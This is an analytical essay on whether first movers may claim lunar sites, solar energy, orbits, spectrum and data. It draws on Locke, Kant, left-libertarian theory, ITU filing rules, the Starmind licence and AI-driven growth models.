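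Money is a poor answer to this kind of objection, because the market price of a crater leaves out what it means to people who would never sell it. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, is open to giving everyone an equal share of the monetary value of Earth's resources, but only as a practical rule for carrying out a more abstract principle of equality. Utrata points to New Zealand, where Māori tribes and the government share guardianship of the Whanganui River and the Te Urewera rainforest. A similar body could protect uses of the Moon that have no price, though it would have to choose guardians from a great many peoples, since the Moon is visible to all of them.

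Digital minds are a more speculative case. If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, it will matter to them who controls the energy and hardware they need. Excluding them because they have no recognised standing would be uncomfortably close to the old reasoning about peoples without recognised law. But if each digital mind counted equally, a company could increase its share by making copies. If eight billion people were dividing a resource equally, a company that added eight billion digital minds and controlled their shares would get half of it. A rule for equal shares therefore has to specify who counts before anyone can gain by creating more claimants.

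### Vetoes, waste, spokesmen and prior ownership

Most of these views do not require joint ownership, which would let any one person block everyone else, as G. A. Cohen's example of two farmers showed. Critics raise this objection against common ownership in general. Mack notes in another Liberty Fund essay that, for Grotius, nobody needs permission to use things that are initially common. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* describes a view on which takers need nobody's consent but owe payment to anyone left with less than their share. Kant also lets the company start work, and his common will makes laws for everyone without each person having to approve each claim.

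Common heritage is more open to objection because it relies on a joint body to make decisions. If that body decides by consensus, a single state can stop a project that nearly everyone wants. Majority voting removes that veto, but it lets countries that pay nothing for the rockets impose terms on the countries that pay for them.

Another objection is that common heritage would waste resources. According to Common Wealth, which defends the principle, free-market think tanks make the familiar arguments that shared resources are overused and attract too little investment.

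The Open Lunar Foundation answers by citing the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. She studied Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals that communities had managed for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. The users agreed on boundaries and on how to make decisions, monitor one another and settle disputes. In 2025 the foundation, with Firefly and other partners, launched the Lunar Ledger, a shared register of activity on the Moon meant to provide this kind of monitoring.

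Ostrom's cases show that sharing can work, but the users were mostly neighbours who depended on the resource and could keep outsiders away. On the Moon, a group of mining companies would fit that description better than humanity as a whole. Rent discourages leaving resources unused more directly, because a company that pays $8 million a year for a ridge has a good reason to use it or give it up. However, taxing a deposit's full value would remove the reward for finding it. A left-libertarian could let the finder keep part of the value by treating discovery as work that adds to it.

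It is also unclear who could speak for humanity. Common Wealth describes a working group of the UN's committee on outer space that is considering rules for space resources. The National Space Society and the Moon Village Association can submit their views as observers. According to Common Wealth, both have space entrepreneurs and venture capitalists on their boards, so they tend to speak for the industry while appearing to represent global civil society. Governments are imperfect representatives too, since a ruler could keep a country's share.

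Left-libertarians partly avoid this problem because they think whoever claims a resource owes the money to individuals, but somebody must still value the sites and collect the rent. Grotius doesn't need anyone to speak for humanity, but only because he lets every navy judge for itself what humanity's rights are. Kant wanted a common legal order to replace such private judgement, so his view depends heavily on an institution that does not yet exist.

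Some libertarians object that these things belonged to nobody, not to everybody. In a symposium at Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012), Mack denied that people have any fundamental, natural and equal right to raw materials. In an exchange published by Liberty Fund, Narveson called the idea that mankind owns the earth in common and equally "untenable". He was answering Vallentyne, who imagined a woman giving her husband land on condition that he pay each of her two adult children a third of its rental value every year. Narveson's theory would allow this, so Vallentyne saw no reason why ownership of natural resources in general could not carry a similar condition. The example shows that such a condition makes sense, but not that it applies to the Moon. The woman could impose it because she owned the land, but the Moon has had no owner who could do the same.

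Yet an unowned Moon does not favour the company either. If nobody owned the ridge, nobody had the authority to shut others out, and the company has to explain how it acquired that authority. Grotius already starts from unowned things, and Kant's argument depends on how a claim affects other people, whoever held the thing before. States can create a common heritage by agreement, much as law and agreement kept an English common open to its commoners, but the agreement binds only those who join it. The objection is most serious for left-libertarians, who need everyone to have an equal claim to things nobody made. Their best argument is that nobody has a better claim than anyone else.

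| View | One person's veto | Idle resources | Who speaks for humanity | Nobody owned it before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access (Grotius) | Survives, since users need no permission | Survives for passage, but weak for things that people use up | Weak, since each user enforces its own view | Survives |
| Provisional claims (Kant) | Survives | Mostly survives, though an unsettled title may deter investors | Weak until a common legal order exists | Survives |
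| Payment for a share (George, Steiner, Otsuka) | Survives | Survives if finders keep part of the value | Partly survives, but somebody must set the rent | In dispute |
| Common heritage (Pardo) | Depends on the voting rule | Most exposed, since work waits for approval | Weak if governments or lobbies speak only for themselves | Survives among states that agree to it |

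## Would a first mover leave enough for others?

If the Moon had a thousand equally good ice craters, a company that took one would do little harm. The claim would satisfy Locke's proviso, and even someone who thought the company owed humanity rent would ask for very little, because nobody would bid much for the site. If there were only three such craters, the same claim could shut other people out for decades. Much of the dispute depends on how much would be left for others, which is very different for a sunlit lunar ridge and for the Sun.

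### One square kilometre of near-constant sunlight

The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5 degrees, so at the poles the Sun stays close to the horizon all year. A few ridges and crater rims there, which astronomers call the peaks of eternal light, are high enough to be sunlit almost all the time. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) estimates that they cover about one square kilometre of the Moon's 38 million.

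No place at the Moon's south pole is permanently lit, at least at the scale that surveys could measure, but four peaks are lit more than 80 per cent of the time. The patches of ground there that get sunlight more than 70 per cent of the time cover only a few hundred square metres each. Ten metres above the ground, a region of 200 by 500 metres gets light more than 90 per cent of the time. The permanently dark craters cover thousands of square kilometres, so a mining company would probably find good sites for solar power scarcer than places to look for ice.

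Elvis, an astronomer, and his co-authors then asked how little equipment it would take to hold a peak. They imagined a state stringing a bare wire, at least 100 metres long, on posts along the ridge to serve as a radio telescope. It would do real science by observing the Sun continuously at wavelengths above ten metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. But any electrical equipment nearby would spoil the signal, and a visitor could easily knock over the posts, which would stand in loose soil.

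The state could keep everyone else off the ridge, one of the most valuable places on the Moon, without claiming it, by asking them to respect an experiment. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from other states, but they must give notice and take precautions against disturbing its normal operations. Any visit would disturb this experiment. Under Article IX, another state could ask for consultations about harmful interference, but no body exists to settle the dispute if the consultations fail.

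Elvis and colleagues think the treaty is ambiguous enough for the state to have a plausible case, though they don't say that its conduct would clearly be lawful. Article II rules out national appropriation by use, occupation "or by any other means", and a rival could argue that the wire is one of those other means. They also suggest testing whether an experiment's effect on others is proportionate to its scientific purpose. They point out that the International Court of Justice was able to decide in 2014 that Japan's whaling was not for scientific purposes.

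The telescope would restrict its owner too, since the owner's solar panels and diggers would ruin the data as much as a rival's would. It is therefore more useful for reserving a ridge, or bargaining over it, than for exploiting it. A state that later replaced the telescope with a power station would lose its scientific excuse, but it would already occupy the ridge.

A power station could also keep others out by blocking their way. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) describes a user who arranges the solar panels and batteries it needs in a ring and joins them with cables on poles. A wheeled rover could get through only by damaging the cables, though one with legs might step over them, and the paper raises the possibility of an arms race.

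Safety concerns would also keep others at a distance. A lander can miss its target by a few hundred metres, and NASA has recommended that new arrivals stay two kilometres from existing equipment. One lander could therefore keep others off a whole ridge. *The Cost of Lunar South-Polar Geometry* (2026) finds that satellite navigation is weakest at the south pole and proposes surface beacons. Better navigation would let spacecraft land closer together, but their engines would still blast rock and dust at nearby equipment, and heavier landers will make that worse. A latecomer could land farther away and send a rover, but a rover can carry much less equipment than the lander that brought it.

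### How technology changes the supply

Since the Sun is so low, taller towers can catch much more light. *Towers on the Peaks of Eternal Light* (2021) calculates how much power all the peaks could supply together. With towers of up to 20 metres, which engineers could build fairly soon, the upper limit is about 6 megawatts at places lit more than 90 per cent of the time, roughly enough for 5,000 American homes. If 70 per cent is enough, the limit rises to 55 megawatts. With towers two kilometres high, which may be possible in the Moon's low gravity, the limits are about 5,270 megawatts at the 90 per cent threshold and 21,000 at the 70 per cent threshold.

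Better technology could increase the best supply almost 900-fold. A defender of an early claim could reasonably say that today's scarcity will not last, and a base could also run on a nuclear reactor and do without the ridge. But the towers would need land, and they would shade one another. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, even a 20-metre tower casts a shadow about 760 metres long on level ground. The company that held the ridge would decide whether anyone built the tall towers there, and could shade its neighbours by building its own.

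Other lunar resources are also more concentrated than the size of the Moon suggests. For each type, Elvis and colleagues typically found fewer than ten important sites, each a few kilometres across. Only six areas on the far side are big and smooth enough for the largest radio telescope cosmologists would like to build. One of them also has an unusual concentration of helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors, and mining it would produce enough radio noise to make the telescope useless.

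### Missions to the same few degrees of latitude

Many planned missions will go to the same small region near the Moon's south pole. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists a Chinese lander bound for a site near Shackleton crater, at about 89 degrees south, and another aiming for between 85 and 89 degrees by 2029. A joint Indian and Japanese rover will explore at around 89 degrees. Blue Origin, the European Space Agency and several companies under contract to NASA have chosen sites within a few degrees of that latitude, and NASA's candidate sites for its next crewed landing are in the same band. According to GovConWire, the first lander for NASA's planned Moon base will go to the ridge that connects to Shackleton.

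NASA already worries that a single robotic landing could keep it out of parts of the Moon. In August 2026, China called off the launch of Chang'e 7, the first of its two landers, a few hours before it was due to lift off to look for ice. Foust (2026) reports in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said afterwards that the United States may have dodged a bullet, because the lander "could have potentially denied access to some of the most interesting spots".

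NASA's own plans are much larger. Its Moon base manager, Carlos García-Galán, expects the base to spread over hundreds of square miles, with drones at the corners to mark its perimeter, according to Fortune (2026). Even 200 square miles would be larger than two of the nine candidate landing areas combined. García-Galán looks forward to saying that "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up". Isaacman says the markers are meant to be respectful of other countries' spacecraft. Mehta asks how large such zones can be, how long they may last and what happens if mining inside one makes work nearby impossible.

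For now, most of the crowding exists only in plans. Foust notes that NASA had promoted four commercial landings for 2026, and that none had launched by late October. Of the four such missions that had flown earlier, only one fully succeeded. These delays and failures leave time to agree on rules, but they also increase a first mover's advantage. A company whose AI systems could build reliable landers might take several of the best sites before anyone else launched.

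### The Sun's output

Sunlight is at the other extreme. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2.2 billion times the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that the Earth intercepts.

With so much energy available, a first mover could take nearly all of it and still leave a great deal. If it took all but one millionth, the rest of humanity would have more than 2,000 times the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. Shared among eight billion people, that would be about 48 gigawatts each, the output of nearly fifty large nuclear reactors. The first mover might pass Nozick's open-use test for a very long time, because nobody else could have used the energy for years.

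But the first mover would have a million times as much energy as everyone else combined. The others could keep their share only as long as it let them, since they could not win a fight. Even without a fight, they would have little influence over anything the first mover cared about. A person can have enough to live on without having as good a share as anyone else, and at this scale the difference is enormous.

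### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world completely. People usually imagine the leader getting it by military force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could get it by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

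In ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate stay the same size relative to each other. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one and would remain so. In an industrial explosion, the growth rate could instead rise as the economy got bigger, because more output would pay for more chips and robots. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

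where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strong the feedback is. Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40 and do not trade, and that *k* is 1/1,800 with time in years. After 15 years they have grown to 120 and 60. After 27 years they are at 600 and 100, and a little less than three years later at 6,000 and about 118. The larger one now produces 98 per cent of the total, although both followed the same rule. The formula would send it to infinity in year 30, so some physical limit must stop it earlier.

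The leader would also pull away if its growth rate were constant but higher than its rival's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander gives the example of a United States that grows by 150 per cent a year and a China that grows by 100 per cent. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise by a factor of 1.25 each year (2.5 ÷ 2). If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush its rival. Yet China would have become about 1,000 times richer, so its people could hardly say that American growth had made them poor.

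This kind of lead might not last. Davidson expects growth to slow once the leader has discovered most of the useful technology, and others could then catch up. But the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. If a country takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it produces 90 per cent of the world's output, its rivals may later match its technology but will have only a tenth of the solar system's energy and materials.

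This could happen even if the leader took no more than its existing share of the world economy. It would be more worrying if a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 90 per cent of the resources. Davidson finds that plausible but leaves the question open.

A single company would have a harder time. Davidson puts the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, at around $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need nearly nine doublings to overtake everyone else. If its AI lead lasted only nine months, its physical capital would have to double every month. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later found it more plausible if AI systems had first improved themselves a great deal.

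### Why the leader might not pull away

Trade is a difficulty for the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if growth depends on size, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. He thinks that is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Breaking off trade would still harm the leader's economy, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But a country whose output doubled every year could recover from even a large loss fairly soon.

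Davidson is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is much easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can take apart any robot they manage to buy. An American AI company would also earn more by selling its systems' advice to factories in Germany than by refusing, and the new robots would then be in Germany. The US government could stop this only by blocking sales that American companies wanted to make. But secrecy could become easier once AI systems do most of the research, since fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

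History suggests that copying can take a very long time. According to Coefficient Giving, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although British inventions have been available to copy for two centuries. China would be much better placed to copy American AI than Mali was to copy British industry. But if copying works only for countries that are already close behind, a first mover could still leave most of the world with very little.

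Members of a winning group might also fear the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This gives members a reason to prefer a rule that protects everyone. That fear would not restrain a single country whose government could prevent such a split.

The contest might also end on Earth before space matters much. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its energy use could double 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Waste heat and the need to leave some light for plants would set a lower limit, but there is still room for years of very fast growth. If one country came to dominate during those years, it would get the rest of the solar system as a result. A rule about space resources would then have to be in force before the contest on Earth ended.

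### Head starts and doubling times

If rivals do reach space, how much the first mover takes depends largely on how long its lead is compared with its industry's doubling time. Suppose two actors start industries of the same size one year apart. Both industries double at the same rate, neither actor interferes with the other, and each claims whatever it builds on until nothing is left.

| Doubling time | Size of the first industry relative to the second | First mover's final share |
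|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

If factories double slowly, a year's head start hardly matters. At about one doubling a year, the rate both Binder and Davidson expect soon after AGI, the same head start gives the first mover two-thirds of the resources, leaving a third for others. Davidson also thinks that factories could eventually double in weeks, in which case a lead of a few months would be enough to take almost the whole solar system. A long lead can have the same effect at slower rates. At one doubling a year, a first mover with six years' head start would end up with more than 98 per cent.

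A slow start in space would help latecomers only if it delayed the leader more than it delayed them. The first factories on the Moon or an asteroid will probably break down often and depend on parts from Earth. If these problems delay everyone equally, the lead stays the same length, but latecomers can skip some of them if the leader makes its solutions public.

Distance would make it harder for one actor to keep control of what it took. A radio signal needs about four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A company could probably run machines throughout the solar system from one headquarters, with some delay. It could not supervise colonies at other stars, and these might soon have different aims. This would prevent one owner from ruling everything, but it would not help people whose probes arrived after every system was occupied.

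### Plenty in total, little in the right place

"Enough, and as good" has to mean enough of something people can use, where they can reach it and when they need it. The Sun's output does not help a lunar base that needs power next week and cannot get onto the ridge. Elvis and colleagues make a similar point about asteroids, where the huge total can hide how few are accessible.

Even in open space, access to sunlight depends on position. Collectors close to the Sun shade the ones behind them, much as towers do on a lunar ridge. A latecomer could build closer in and take a first mover's light, or the first mover could take the closest orbits and leave the others in its shadow. Although there is more than enough light for everyone, somebody would have to decide who may build where.

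Early sites also make later ones easier to get. A company with the only power supply at the lunar pole can mine ice and make fuel sooner, and so reach the asteroids sooner. It might truthfully say at each step that plenty was left, while each step made it less likely that anyone else would reach what remained. Judging each claim separately would miss this effect, so a limit would have to apply to an actor's total holdings.

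Supporters of a first-come rule may also be wrong about who will benefit from it. Elvis and colleagues point out that the first user of the peaks may not be the first user of the asteroids, which are worth far more. A country that insisted on permanent rights to a ridge in 2030 might find a rival using the same rule to claim the asteroids in 2040.

### What evidence would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about measurable things. For the lunar pole, the most useful evidence would be better maps. Elvis and colleagues report signs of surface ice in only 3.5 per cent of the cold, dark areas, and a highly uncertain estimate of a billion tonnes of water in total, about a thirty-fifth of what Lake Mead can hold. When scientists mapped the Moon's thorium three times as sharply, the deposits turned out to be more concentrated than they had looked. A claim to one crater will do little harm if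 rovers find usable ice in dozens, but will matter a great deal if they find it in only three. It would also help to know how soon reactors can replace sunlight, and how close together landers can safely touch down.

The leader's final share of the solar system would depend mainly on how quickly an industry that builds its own machines doubles in size, first on Earth and then beyond it, compared with how long rivals take to match the leading AI systems. If rivals need six months, the leader would end up with about 59 per cent if factories double once a year, and over 98 per cent if they double every month.

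A country's share of launches matters most while space industry still brings its equipment from Earth, because its share of the industry would then be about the same as its share of launches. Once a factory can make nearly all its parts from local rock, a rival with very few launches needs to land only one working factory, and when it lands matters more than how many rockets the rival has. The share of parts that a factory still has to import would show how close that point is.

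## What first-come rules have done with orbits, radio spectrum and data

For decades, governments have used a first-come rule to allocate radio frequencies and the associated orbits to satellite operators, so anyone who proposes such a rule for the Moon can look at how it has turned out. Companies have also treated data, inventions and unclaimed software as open to the first taker, although people can copy these things without using them up.

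### How a government joins the queue

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the queue of filings for satellite orbits and radio frequencies. Only governments can file, so a company that wants to run 1,000 satellites in low orbit has to ask its own government to do it.

1. Its government sends the ITU a description of the system, including the frequencies, the orbits and the strength of the signals. Nobody has to show that the satellites exist.
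2. The ITU checks the plan against the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs the use of radio, and publishes it. This takes about four months, and other governments then have four months to comment, as Karina explains in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (2024).
3. The government negotiates with those whose earlier systems the new one might disturb. Priority depends on the date the ITU received each filing, so a latecomer may have to change its design to fit around satellites that nobody has built yet.
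4. The government sends in the final details, and the ITU records them in its Master International Frequency Register. Other governments must then take the system into account. If some negotiations fail, the ITU can still record the system, but the operator has to end any harmful interference it causes.
5. The company must start using the frequencies within seven years of the filing, or the claim expires. One satellite in one orbital plane is enough, according to Zhang's *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (2022).
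6. After those seven years, the company has two more years to launch 10 per cent of its satellites, five to launch half and seven to launch them all.

The company therefore needs one satellite by year 7, 100 by year 9, 500 by year 12 and all 1,000 by year 14. It never owns an orbit, but it can object when a later system would interfere with its signals, and later operators have to plan around its system.

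### Paper satellites

Filing is cheap and an early place in the queue can be valuable, so governments file for satellites that may never exist, known in the industry as paper satellites. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had about 100,000 people and no space programme, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit. Satellites in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, match the Earth's rotation and so appear motionless from the ground. Established operators objected, and Tonga ended up with six positions and began renting them to foreign companies. The objectors, who had got their own positions free under the same rule, saw this as profiteering.

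After a review that its members called for in 1994, the ITU introduced "administrative due diligence", which made operators name the companies that would build and launch their satellites. Members also discussed deposits but did not adopt them. The ITU sets its filing fees to recover processing costs, so the fees do not reflect what the orbit or frequency is worth.

The problem grew anyway once companies began planning constellations of thousands of small satellites. In *One million (paper) satellites* (2023), Andrew Falle and colleagues counted filings since 2017 for more than a million satellites, including one filing from Rwanda for more than 300,000.

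### The Bogotá Declaration and reserved positions

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it, and that anyone placing a satellite there would need their permission. They wanted to treat the stretches above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind.

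Other states rejected the claim, mostly because they thought the Outer Space Treaty ruled it out. It was also a poor remedy for the unfairness its signatories complained about. A satellite above Kenya can serve much of Africa, but the declaration would have given nothing to poor countries that were not on the equator.

The equatorial countries' complaint that the queue favoured those with money and technology had more success. ITU members had already accepted in 1973 that countries should have equitable access to the orbit, and in 1988 they agreed on a plan that set aside at least one geostationary position, with some spectrum, for every member state to serve its own territory. Ofcom's *Procedures for the Management of Satellite Filings* describes separate procedures for these planned frequencies, which operate alongside the ordinary queue.

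A state keeps its reserved position even if it can't afford a satellite. This has left some of the spectrum unused for decades, but it has also kept some available for states that arrived late. The plans cover only geostationary orbit. Nothing is reserved in low orbit, where nearly all of the new constellations will go, so a country that wants to launch a constellation there in 2045 will rank behind every earlier claimant.

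### The deadlines of 2019

Before 2019, an operator could launch one satellite and keep its claim for thousands. The ITU calls such behaviour "warehousing", which its *Regulation of satellite systems* defines as reserving frequencies and orbits without using them. According to the ITU, members added the 10, 50 and 100 per cent deployment milestones so that the register would reasonably reflect what operators had launched.

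An operator that misses a milestone loses part of its claim but keeps the rest, which discourages exaggeration without destroying a working business. If the company with 1,000 planned satellites has only 40 in orbit at year 9, the ITU cuts its claim to 400, ten times the number in orbit. The limit falls to twice the number in orbit at year 12, and to the number in orbit at year 14.

The main weakness is that the first deadline requiring more than one satellite comes nine years after the filing. Until then, everyone behind the company in the queue has to allow for its full plan. That is a long time if industry is growing quickly, since a factory system that doubled every year would be 512 times as large after nine years.

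### The filings of 2025 and 2026

China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025 (CGTN, 2026). A newly registered research institute filed for two of the constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. The CTC-1 filing already included the detailed request that starts coordination with other governments, according to isstracker.pl's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*.

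Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the filings are too large to be a near-term plan and that China is using the filing process as a strategic weapon. Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*, a China Daily article, stress that the filings must still pass technical review and meet the milestones. Both could be right. If the milestones apply to all the frequencies in the filings, China needs only one satellite in each of the two constellations by the end of 2032, but about 9,700 in each by the end of 2034.

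The largest plan comes from the American company SpaceX. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX argued in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that they would help meet surging demand for AI computing. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company also asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and its surety bond, which is money that an operator forfeits if it fails to build. SpaceX also wanted to skip the processing round, in which the FCC considers competing applications together.

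The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind system on 25 November. It set deadlines that match the ITU's: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Five of the nine companies known to be planning orbital data centres are American, but only SpaceX has approval so far, as Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

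SpaceX did not have to post a bond for its million-satellite system. The FCC's older rules capped the bond for such a system at $5 million, which would have been $5 per satellite.

The licence does little to shut others out of the radio spectrum. Starmind may use its frequencies only for backup and emergencies, cannot claim protection from interference, and must stop transmitting if it causes harm, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. But the satellites will take up room in orbit, which no international body allots. The ITU's control over orbits comes from its control over radio, and Starmind will communicate mainly by laser, which the Radio Regulations do not cover. A constellation of this kind could therefore fill an orbit while claiming hardly any spectrum.

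Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that objected to the licence, but his argument rests on figures that others can check. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of SpaceX's Starship rocket. If all of them carried only Starmind satellites until November 2040, each would need to carry about 490 to complete the fleet. The FCC also accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX intends to put nearly all of the fleet higher.

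Amazon's licence for its Leo broadband constellation required 1,616 satellites, half the total, by 30 July 2026. In June it had 331, according to TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026). The FCC waived the deadline but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, as Stan reports in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (2026). Amazon has since fallen further behind, because a failure in November grounded the Vulcan rocket, which it had booked to launch nearly half of the constellation.

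SpaceX opposed the extension. Strict enforcement would have weakened the main American competitor to its Starlink network, so a deadline that prevents hoarding can also protect the company that is already ahead. The FCC's compromise seems sensible for that reason. It penalizes Amazon for being late, but customers may still get a second network.

| System | Satellites filed for or licensed | Satellites in orbit | First deadline for more than one satellite |
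|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filings, as of June 2026 | 244,000 | 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites of all kinds | End of 2034 for CTC-1 and CTC-2 |
| SpaceX's Starmind | 1,000,000 | None under the new licence | November 2035 |
| Amazon Leo, as of June 2026 | 3,232 | 331 | July 2026, which the FCC waived |

China has filed for at least 128 times as many satellites as it has in orbit, based on figures in Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026).

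Regulators can also grant a large request in stages. SpaceX asked for almost 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. By January 2026 the FCC had authorised 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest. The FCC could have done the same with Starmind, and seen how the first satellites behaved before deciding on the later ones.

### Selling spectrum

Governments have found other ways to allocate spectrum within their own borders. In the 1980s the United States gave away mobile-phone licences by lottery. The winners of the licence for Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The FCC began holding auctions in 1994, and one sale in 2021 raised about $81 billion. An auction makes it expensive to claim spectrum and leave it unused, and the public gets the money.

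Auctions can also leave room for newcomers. In 2000 Britain auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile phones and reserved one for a new entrant. The sale still raised £22.5 billion.

New Zealand's 1990 auction of radio spectrum licences was less successful. The highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid, and some licences attracted almost no competition. One company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The only bidder for a lunar site could also pay very little, unless the government set a minimum price.

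Satellite operators mostly avoid auctions. In 2000 the US Congress barred the FCC from auctioning spectrum for international satellite services. Operators had feared that every country they served would make them buy the same frequencies again. But some of this spectrum has a high market value. In 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's $17 billion purchase of frequencies that let satellites connect directly to mobile phones, and set deadlines for using them. The previous holder, EchoStar, receives the money rather than the public.

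### Whether data is there for the taking

English landowners spent centuries fencing off common fields. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), the legal scholar James Boyle argued that governments were now letting companies fence off ideas and facts by extending intellectual property to things like gene sequences and collections of data. He thought the economic case for enclosure was much weaker for ideas and facts than for land, because they can't be overused.

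The remaining argument is that nobody will pay to collect facts that competitors can copy. Europe tested this in 1996 by creating a special right over databases, while the United States did not create one. The European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and could not show that it had led to more databases.

Boyle worried about things that had been free for everyone becoming private, while Julie Cohen, another legal scholar, was more concerned about who gets to treat something as free. In *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2018), she described how companies treat records of what people click, buy and say as raw material that nobody owns until somebody processes it. She argued that the law creates this supply of ownerless data, because legislators and courts give people few rights over these records but let companies use secrecy and contracts to protect what they make from them.

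Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and call the practice data colonialism. Colonisers described land as simply there to take, and technology companies describe data in much the same way. Couldry and Mejias compare online terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud in Spanish to people who could not understand it. In their view, data collection and conquest have the same economic function, to take a resource on terms that its sources had no part in setting, though they do not claim that collecting data is as violent as conquest was.

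Copying data, unlike fencing off land, leaves people with the data they had. This is a good reply to the charge of dispossession, and it makes "colonialism" a misleading word for much of what happens to data. But someone whose medical records a company has copied still loses privacy.

It also leaves out what happens after the first companies have made their copies. Many websites began telling automated collectors to stay away once they realised AI companies were using their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used training set had become fully off limits. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Companies that had collected such material earlier already had copies. The first takers can therefore gain a lasting advantage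 from data even though they did not use any of it up, and some of the restrictions that keep latecomers out were introduced in response to them.

### Software that nobody can trace

An AI system could become ownerless if it kept running after everyone had lost track of who made it. If the software sits on servers that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm by accession, much as a landowner owns the bees that nest on his land. If it has moved to a cloud service, Fagan would apply first possession and give it to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes charge of it. The cloud company would have no special claim, because it did nothing to attract the software and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. If an ownerless system was harmful or not worth the trouble of catching, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

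Fagan defends first possession on the grounds that it puts useful software back to work quickly and gives it an owner who can pay taxes and answer for damage. He does not think it would discourage people from building AI systems, since nobody plans to lose one by accident. But in his example, a system worth 100 is worth only 90 to a builder who expects a 10 per cent chance of losing it, so a builder with costs of 91 would give up. If finders could keep the systems they captured, people would start searching for poorly guarded ones, and builders would have to expect more losses. The company with the most capable AI would probably be the best at this.

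Internet domain names have already moved from a first-come rule to accession. Registrars first gave out names to whoever asked, and speculators registered the names of well-known companies to sell to them at high prices. Courts, and then Congress in a 1999 law, gave trademark owners a right to claim those names. Fagan sees the same pattern in street parking, which is open to all until the street gets crowded and the city starts issuing residents' permits. In his view, first-come rules give way to accession when a resource becomes more valuable.

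That is encouraging, because it means governments sometimes abandon a first-come rule that is working badly. But the new rule benefited people who already owned a trademark or lived on the street. If governments applied accession on the Moon, the company that built a base would get the resources near it, and a latecomer would do no better than under first possession.

### Patents on what AI invents

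A US court decided in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about UK law in 2023. In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The office now treats AI systems as tools and asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete, working invention in mind.

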